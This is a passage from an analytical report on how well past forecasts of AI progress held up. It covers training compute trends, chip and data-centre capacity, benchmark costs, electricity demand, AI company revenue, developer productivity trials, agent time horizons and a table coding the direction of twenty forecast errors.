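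The choice of systems and dates affected the slope more. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that begins the series in 2012, took about 0.0055 petaFLOPS-days. Deep Speech 2, a speech system from the end of 2015, took 0.30. That is 5.8 doublings in 39 months, or one every 6.7 months. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from October 2017, took over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, which adds 12.4 doublings in the next 22 months, or one every 1.8 months. The 3.4-month line therefore averages three fairly slow years with two much faster ones. During the faster years, researchers learned to spread training over many chips and became willing to pay for them.

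The series also included systems that did not set records for computation. DQN, a 2013 program that played Atari games, used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's computation. A low point near the start of a series steepens the fitted line just as a high point near the end does.

In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. It wrote in 2018 that it would be a mistake to be confident that the fast trend after 2012 would stop soon. But according to Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), the computation used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings.

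Estimates based on longer records showed slower growth. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that training computation had doubled about every six months since deep learning began. Epoch AI later used this result to examine when growth would have to slow further.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
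| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| The whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

The trend line for each period is steeper than the line for both periods together because the second line starts about twenty times lower than the first one ends. The first period ends with a few exceptionally large runs, and ordinary systems took years to catch up with them. An analyst whose data end at such a peak gets a slope that is too steep and starts the forecast too high.

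Sevilla's group preferred another explanation, in which a separate class of very large systems split off from the rest in late 2015. Computing power for systems in that class doubled every three months until the end of 2017 and about every nine months afterwards, while it grew at a steady pace for the others. The AlphaGo programs do not fully explain the trend under either account. Removing the two largest of them from the full data left the middle estimate of the slope unchanged, though it made the data much less noisy.

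In 2026, the estimated doubling time still depends on which system is chosen as the starting point. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train, 50 million times as many as GPT-1 in 2018. The table shows the average doubling time between several earlier systems and GPT-6 Astra, which is dated to mid-2026.

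| Starting system | Date | Growth to GPT-6 Astra | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 2 billion times | 5.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 6,000 times | 8.3 months |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | about 50 million times | 3.8 months |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3,000 times | 6.4 months |

Measuring growth from GPT-1, a small model for its time, nearly reproduces the 2018 trend. Measuring from a record-setting system eight months earlier gives a doubling time more than twice as long.

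### Extending the line until the money ran out

Several people saw early that the growth could not last. Carey (2018) addressed the question in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of OpenAI's post. Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave it the fullest treatment, extending the trend to see when it would become absurd. They priced computation at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the cheapest advertised cloud rate they could find, and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. Both assumptions kept the estimated cost of training low, so that they would not exaggerate the problem.

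| What the largest training run would cost as much as | Date on the 3.4-month trend |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy | June 2026 |

Falling prices delayed the last date only slightly. It came five months later if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it doubled every two. Large errors in other inputs also made little difference. The forecast put the number of AI chips reaching data centres at about 35 million a year, and projected that by December 2025 a single training run would need all of them for three years. If the chip estimate had been ten times too low, that date would have come only a year later,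 because a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in about eleven months.

This is a good way to forecast a trend break because it requires knowing only that something must stop the growth, not what will. It also gives a latest date for the break that holds even if the data are bad. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years if it had not already, and they were right. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. Extending the 2018 trend to Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives more than 5 billion petaFLOPS-days, which is nearly ten doublings too high.

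They were less accurate about what came next. They thought that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computation, and that even a $13 billion training run was improbable in the near term. Training computation kept growing about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and would have cost around $2.6 billion at the prices they used. Growth slowed but did not stop, so a reader who took "unsustainable" to mean that scaling was over would have forecast far too little computation.

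They also overstated how well the trend had held, writing that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3 in 2020. By their own figures, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, which works out to one doubling every 4.8 months over almost eight years.

### What the Metaculus questions measured

In the Metaculus tournament, the crowd forecast too much progress on computing power and too little on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy found the difference between the two categories too large to attribute to chance, and some of the crowd's biggest misses were on computing questions. But those questions were about measures such as the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers (the TOP500 list) and the number of calculations per second that the best graphics chip offers per dollar.

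The TOP500 is a poor measure of the computing power used for AI, because scientists use most of the supercomputers on it for simulations. Some of the fastest, such as Japan's Fugaku, which led the list in 2021, contain no graphics chips. AI companies buy their own clusters and don't have to submit them to the list. A forecaster who correctly expected AI to need vastly more computation could still lose points when the TOP500 grew slowly.

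The price question had a different flaw, which was that it counted only standard 32-bit calculations. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 offered only 5% more of these per dollar than its chip of 2017. Over the same years, Nvidia made training two to three times faster by letting chips work with less precise numbers, which are good enough for AI. The choice of unit may therefore be part of the reason the crowd's forecasts of computing power were too high. The questions also came due before most of the 2023 boom in chip sales.

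### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. It estimated how much computation such a system would need, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs or the total performed by all animals over the course of evolution. It then estimated how quickly the supply of computation would grow, given rising budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the calculations for the same result counts as a doubling of supply, so forecasters multiply the growth from all three sources and call the total effective compute. The resulting forecast was the 2050s.

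Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared these growth rates with later estimates, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data.

| Yearly growth | Cotra in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | close to the later estimate | not far from Cotra's |
| Computation per dollar | close to the later estimate | not far from Cotra's |
| Length of training runs | left out | about 1.4 times |
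| Computation used, all three combined | about 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware were impressive, since in 2020 nobody had yet built the data centres they implied. The forecast of computation used was modestly too low, about as one would expect from leaving out growth in the length of training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.4 times a year. Most of the error came from algorithms, which account for six of the almost eight doublings that separate growth of 3.6 times a year from growth of 10.7 times a year over five years.

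The algorithm figure came mainly from one paper. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images, and found that the amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra reduced this rate because she reasoned that researchers progress faster on a narrow test they can optimise directly than on a broadly capable system. Her figure was 0.4 doublings a year below Hernandez and Brown's trend, which was itself 0.8 below the later estimate. About two thirds of the error therefore came from the data and one third from her reduction.

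Alexander attributes the first part to algorithms improving much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had pointed to her warning.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for the method, because correcting one or two numbers would have made a 2020 forecast look prescient. That reading is generous, because the date depends on both the supply of computation and the amount such a system requires, and events have tested only the model's estimates of supply. Its estimates of the amount required remain untested, except that the lowest already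 look wrong. The model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely, partly because it treated the growth rates as single fixed numbers.

### Chips and data centres in 2026

Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100 equivalents, which compare chips' performance with that of Nvidia's H100. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that sales measured this way grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since, doubling every nine months. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted a 36-fold rise, but sales rose about sixfold. The forecast would have been off by 2.5 doublings, the same amount by which the 2018 trend line missed GPT-3.

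There are signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chip data tend to move in steps. Performance per dollar, for example, was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts average growth since 2023 at 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, which is faster than the most optimistic case Lohn and Musser considered.

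A forecast based on a single quarter can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. But about 65% of the rise came from shipping more chips, and the rest came from a switch to a more powerful model, which a company cannot repeat every quarter.

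The largest single data centres, by contrast, grew faster than the 2019–2025 trend implied. Over that period the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and extending the nine-month trend from there gives about 500,000 for late May 2026. Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of about 760,000 by then, and Epoch AI (2026) puts the recent doubling time at seven months.

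Forecasts based on construction plans were also too low. Epoch AI's June list of planned sites showed none larger than 1.1 million H100 equivalents before October 2027, but the largest site, Colossus 2, had reached about 1.5 million by early November 2026. Construction plans leave out capacity that companies have not yet announced or decide to add later. They should still be a good guide over short periods, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and outsiders can observe the construction.

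The two methods now give different forecasts for January 2028. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents, which implies a doubling time of nearly eleven months from the November figure. The trend of doubling every seven months gives 6 million. If the plans prove as incomplete as they did in June, the actual figure will fall between the two forecasts.

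Growth in the computing power used to train AI systems may slow because training runs can't keep getting longer, a limit that the past trend doesn't show. Developers have been training for longer each year, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive before they finish. Epoch AI expects the leading systems to reach that limit in about 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth would drop from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers bought chips faster to compensate. Growth may already be slowing. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than double Grok 4's, though the fivefold trend implies more than two doublings a year. However, the two estimates come from different analysts, and some developers may have trained a larger system without disclosing it.

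Spending has kept growing so far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

### The price of a given score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. Better chips can explain only about a sixth of this decline on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest probably comes from smaller and more efficient models.

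The published summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example in which the cost fell much faster than average. In less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate that ranged from tenfold to a thousandfold depending on the level of performance.

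Part of the spread may come from the choice of starting date. The first model to reach a new score is usually the most expensive one available, so a price series that begins with that model starts at a peak, just as a training trend that ends with AlphaGo Zero ends at one. The 13-fold average fall across several tests is a better basis for a forecast than the fall on any one test.

### Electricity for data centres

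In late 2025 the LEAP panel forecast the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists the International Energy Agency's estimate of 36 gigawatts for 2024. The median forecast was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among members of the public, all within the agency's range of 62 to 108.

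The experts' figure implies growth of about 17% a year, which is very slow for this area. The world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that rose by half every year, it would reach 76 gigawatts by the end of 2030, not counting other uses of data centres. Third parties expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025. Some of this capacity is at sites too small to count as hyperscale, and company plans can be delayed, but the lower half of the agency's range already looks unlikely.

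The best argument for a slowdown is financial. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that by June 2026 the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate. The companies can borrow to spend more, but borrowing cannot sustain the recent growth in spending for many years. Lohn and Musser reasoned similarly in 2022. They correctly identified the break in the trend but gave little idea of how much growth would remain after it.

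Forecasters have predicted an electricity boom from computing before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used 8% of American electricity, that computers of all kinds used 13%, and that the digital economy could use half the grid's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found the internet figure about eight times too high. They estimated that office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity, or 3% including telephone networks and electronics factories.

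Most of that error came from the starting estimate. Starting from 13% instead of 3% made the forecast 2.1 doublings too high, while the projected growth from 13% to 50% added 1.9 doublings. That growth did not happen either. The laboratory later estimated that electricity use by American data centres nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose 24% over the next five years and grew only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, when it was 1.8% of the national total. Internet traffic kept growing, but operators ran more work on each server and moved it into more efficient buildings.

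A forecast of flat demand based on this would have been too low, since data centres' share had reached 4.4% by 2023. Analysts have better starting figures now than in 1999, because they can derive them from chip makers' financial reports. It is still uncertain how far efficiency will offset growth. So far, efficiency has not reduced spending on AI. Anthropic's computing bill has risen fourfold even though the price of a given score has fallen 13-fold a year.

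## Forecasts of revenue, use at work and economic effects

Revenue, use at work and employment depend on customers, employers and regulators as well as on better models. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low two years in a row, while many predictions about jobs, cars and public opinion were too early.

### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The AI Digest survey's median revenue forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was 0.93 doublings too low. That miss combines any error in the revenue figure respondents started from with any error in the growth they added to it.

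| | Revenue at the end of 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4 times | $16 billion |
| Same growth from the corrected start | $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion |
| What happened | $6.4 billion | 4.8 times | $30.4 billion |

The low starting figure accounts for 0.45 doublings and the low growth for 0.48, so each explains about half of the miss.

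This split assumes that respondents treated $4.7 billion as the current level. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and some respondents may have projected growth from then. Growing 2.5-fold a year from August, $4.7 billion becomes $6.4 billion by December 2024 and $16 billion by December 2025, which matches the median forecast. In that case, the error came entirely from growth speeding up from 2.5-fold to almost fivefold a year, and not from the old figure. Too few respondents explained their arithmetic to tell which starting date they used.

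Epoch AI also considered whether people had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. If annualised revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies took in about $15 billion over the year, so a forecast of $16 billion would have been very accurate. But the survey had given respondents annualised figures as a starting point. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine mentioned annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year's total, and 22 were unclear.

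Forecasts for 2026 were too low again. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

Quarterly figures are a poor guide to how long such growth will last. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown 144%. Over a year, growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by 35, while growth of 47% a quarter would multiply it by 4.7, about the pace of the whole industry in 2025. The second quarter was exceptional, and a forecast that extended its growth rate would have been far too high within three months.

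Use of AI at work has also grown faster than most forecasters expected, though by a smaller margin. Todd reports that most members of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, half a doubling higher. His forecast of 12% by 2027 would require just over one more doubling.

### Public concern

The AI Digest survey also asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% in late 2024. Respondents correctly expected it to rise, but their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, which was 1.7 doublings above the actual share of about 0.625%.

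Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a round number. Round numbers produce large errors when the starting level is under half a percent, and even 1% would have been 0.7 doublings too high. The few people who forecast more than 5% did so because they expected AI to disrupt the job market and worries about its safety to spread.

The question also sets a very high bar, because each person names only the most important problem. In a poll of a thousand people, 0.625% is about six of them. Many more can worry about AI without ranking it above prices or immigration. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A forecaster who expected public worry to grow was right in that sense, but wrong about how many people would name AI as the most important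 problem.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and researchers projecting the workforce to 2055 expect a shortage to persist.

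Hinton drew a conclusion about jobs from a claim about skill, and the headcount data test only the conclusion. He was less wrong about skill, at least for narrow tasks. In 2017 a Stanford team reported a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. If software did all the reading, each radiologist could handle at most 1.6 times as many patients, and hospitals were already short of staff. The headcount data stop in 2023, so they don't show what newer models may do to hiring.

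Companies also set dates for driverless cars, and missed them.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing the system, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016: private car ownership will all but end in major US cities by 2025 | Most households in nearly all of those cities still own a car |
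| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with staff riding in the cars |

The technology itself was not so late. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Expansion took much longer because Waymo had to map and test each new area and obtain permits, and its cars were expensive. In late 2025 its fleet had about 2,500 cars, one four-hundredth of the number Musk had promised for 2020.

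Since then, underestimating progress has also become a risk. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, a doubling every seven months. A forecast in 2022, when Argo closed, that driverless taxis would not arrive this decade would soon have proved wrong.

### Developers who expected to be faster

In early 2025 METR tested whether AI tools speed up programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

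The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. Tasks with AI took nearly twice as long as the economists expected. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

That last result matters most for forecasting. Someone who misjudges a benchmark score learns the true figure when the next model comes out, but the developers did not notice their error even after doing the work themselves. Surveys of how much time people think they save are therefore weak evidence for a forecast of productivity. The trial covered a narrow case, though, in which people who knew their code very well used the tools of early 2025.

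METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks.

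If the 18% is about right, the developers' forecast of 24% was reasonable but early, though the evidence is too noisy to say much more. The trial broke down because few people who rely on a tool will work without it so that researchers can measure its effect. OpenAI's researchers are also reluctant to give up coding agents. In a company survey that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. Since METR's developers misjudged their own speed, that answer shows how much the researchers value the tools, not how much faster they work.

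### Task lengths inside AI companies

Many people treat METR's time horizon as a guide to when AI will do ordinary jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often post the chart with the message that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. In November 2026 Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict that reading.

Naam compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by benchmarks. He estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into METR's units. For matching models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about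 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Some of that gap comes from the conversion. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Doubling every 3.6 months from there gives about 8 hours by September, which is 40 times OpenAI's internal figure rather than 133 times. Errors in METR's human completion times can't explain the remaining gap. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

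#### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge the company's coding agents. The classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for the tasks researchers had given the agents, and decided whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes. In November it published new figures using a revised method. EconoTimes reports these figures as the share of tasks that agents finished without human help.

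| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives the odds of success as (h / t)^β. Applying it to these figures, with t set to the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a rough horizon h for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
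| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. OpenAI's 80% horizon almost stopped growing for seven months, which agrees with his claim that the internal horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts predicted. However, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is only modestly slower than METR's doubling every 3.6 months. The gap between the horizons themselves is also smaller, at about 18 times if METR's is 40 hours.

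Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the calculation shows that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figure matters to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, while the 50% figure matters more to someone who can check the result and try again.

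#### Why the two measures differ

Where it could, METR timed people doing its tasks, using people who were new to the work. OpenAI used a classifier to estimate task times. If those estimates assumed a researcher who already knew the code, they would be shorter for the same task, and so would the internal horizon.

The tasks also differ. METR writes clear instructions and a test for success. Researchers in a company ask for whatever they need, sometimes vaguely, and they change what they ask for as the agents improve. OpenAI cautioned that such changes could affect its comparison between March and October. If researchers have been handing over harder work, the figures understate how much agents have improved.

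One of three objections that Naam answers in an addendum is that some requests may be impossible, such as finding a bug that isn't there. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the October value of β, about 0.66, the measured 80% horizon would then be an eighth as long as the 80% horizon on possible requests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the share of impossible requests, and a careful classifier might have marked some of them as uncertain and left them out.

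Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, and METR's estimate of faster progress there rests largely on redacted evidence. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) supports Naam's side, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work. METR's and Google's assessments could both be correct, since they concern different companies.

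A single in-company horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) highlighted this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

METR (2026) accepts part of the criticism, noting in July that the problems in AI research benchmarks often do not reflect work at the frontier, and that most of these benchmarks lack a human baseline or have one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work. Naam credits METR with trying to fix this and calls many of the forecasters' past predictions stunningly accurate. His data show that forecasters should not use METR's trend on its own to date the automation of research, though they do not show that the trend is wrong as a record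 of performance on METR's tasks.

### Businesses and jobs

Forecasts of rapid disruption at work have fared worse than forecasts of revenue. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The prediction has not failed, because the five years run until 2030, but the first year passed without anything on that scale. In October 2026 Todd found that he and most other forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

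Businesses have adopted AI quickly compared with older technologies, but slowly compared with the rise in benchmark scores. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures from December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. A quarter of businesses can use AI while it assists with a far smaller share of work tasks, because an employer counts as a user if a few people open a chatbot.

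The evidence on jobs points to an effect on young workers, but this is disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

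Estimates of how many jobs AI has prevented depend on a forecast of employment without AI. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause. This gap compares the outcome with an extended trend, as log2(T / O) does in the error formula, but is measured in jobs. If white-collar hiring would have slowed without AI, AI did not cause all of the gap.

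### What slows the effects down

Companies need time to fit AI into the way people already work, even in ideal conditions. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October $2,400. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's September figures, noted that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most used them more hesitantly. Ordinary firms, which have less expertise and no easy access to the engineers who built the tool, will probably adapt more slowly. Heavy use by a minority may also help explain how AI companies' revenue could soar while AI assisted with only a small share of work.

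Reliability limits how much work a person can hand over. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 60% of the time, so somebody has to check its work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Checking takes more effort when a person has to judge the result than when a computer can run a test. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, gave choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm.

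Tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall gain. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, and people then spend most of their time on the unchanged half. OpenAI expects this in its own research, where the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Extrapolating from the fast half therefore overstates the gain for the whole job, and the error grows as that half gets faster.

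Developers can raise benchmark scores without a regulator's permission, but regulators can stop the use of a technology that works most of the time. California suspended the driverless permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Hospitals also have to decide who is liable when software misreads a scan.

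When a task becomes cheaper, people often buy more of it, which can protect the jobs of those who do it and raise the revenue of the company selling the tool. Forecasters who counted the tasks AI could take over tended to leave this out, as did those who expected falling prices to hold down AI companies' sales. Leaving it out can make forecasts of job losses too high and forecasts of revenue too low.

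## Which features of a trend predict the direction of error

The laboratory experiments suggest that people extend short, striking and poorly sourced trends too far, and long, steady ones not far enough. The table codes twenty AI forecasts with known outcomes so readers can compare the errors with the features of each trend.

Past results are the number of scores or readings that forecasters could have seen, given as a range where nobody has published a count. A measure is new if its makers published it less than two years before the forecast, and backdated if they also worked out values for earlier years. An open scale has no ceiling. The last column compares forecast progress with actual progress, so a forecast whose predicted date was too late counts as too low.

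| What was forecast | Past results | Source of data | Measure | Scale | Forecasters | Years ahead | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 1 | independent | new | capped | Hypermind crowd | 1 | too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 1 | independent | new | capped | Hypermind crowd | 1 | too low |
| CIFAR-10 robustness, June 2022 | 3–9 | independent | older | capped | Hypermind crowd | 1 | too high |
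| MMLU, June 2023 | 2 | developer | new | capped | Hypermind crowd | 1 | too low |
| MATH, 2024 | 2 | developer | new | capped | superforecasters | 2 | too low |
| Largest training run, 2020 | 15 | developer | new, backdated | open | fitted line | 2 | too high |
| Growth of effective compute, 2020–2025 | 3–9 | mixed | new, backdated | open | one researcher | 5 | too low |
| Win at Angry Birds, 2019 | 3–9 | independent | older | event | AI researchers | 3 | too high |
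| Famous mathematics problem, 2054 | 0 | none | none | event | AI researchers | 29 | too low |
| FrontierMath 2025, asked before o3 | 1 | independent | new | capped | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too low |
| FrontierMath 2025, asked after o3 | 2 | developer | new | capped | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 3–9 | developer | new | capped | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too high |
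| Cybench, 2025 | 3–9 | mixed | new | capped | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too low |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 3–9 | mixed | new | capped | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too low |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 1 or 2 | independent | new | high ceiling | AI Digest respondents | 1 | about right |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | 3–9 | companies and press | older | open | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too low |
| Public concern, 2025 | 10+ | independent | older | share near zero | AI Digest respondents | 1 | too high |
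| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 1 or 2 | independent | new | capped | LEAP experts | 1 | too low |
| METR's 50% time horizon, 2026 | 10+ | independent | new, backdated | open | one researcher | 1 | too low |
| Tesla robotaxis, 2020 | 0 | developer | none | open | company leader | 1 | too high |

Twelve forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was about right. These labels are judgements made after the outcomes were known, and another coder might label several of the forecasts differently.

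### Length of the record

Forecasts based on short records were too low more often than too high, the opposite of what we would expect if short trends tempted people to extend them too far. Among the ten forecasts with two or fewer past results, seven were too low and two too high. Among the three with ten or more, one was too low and two too high.

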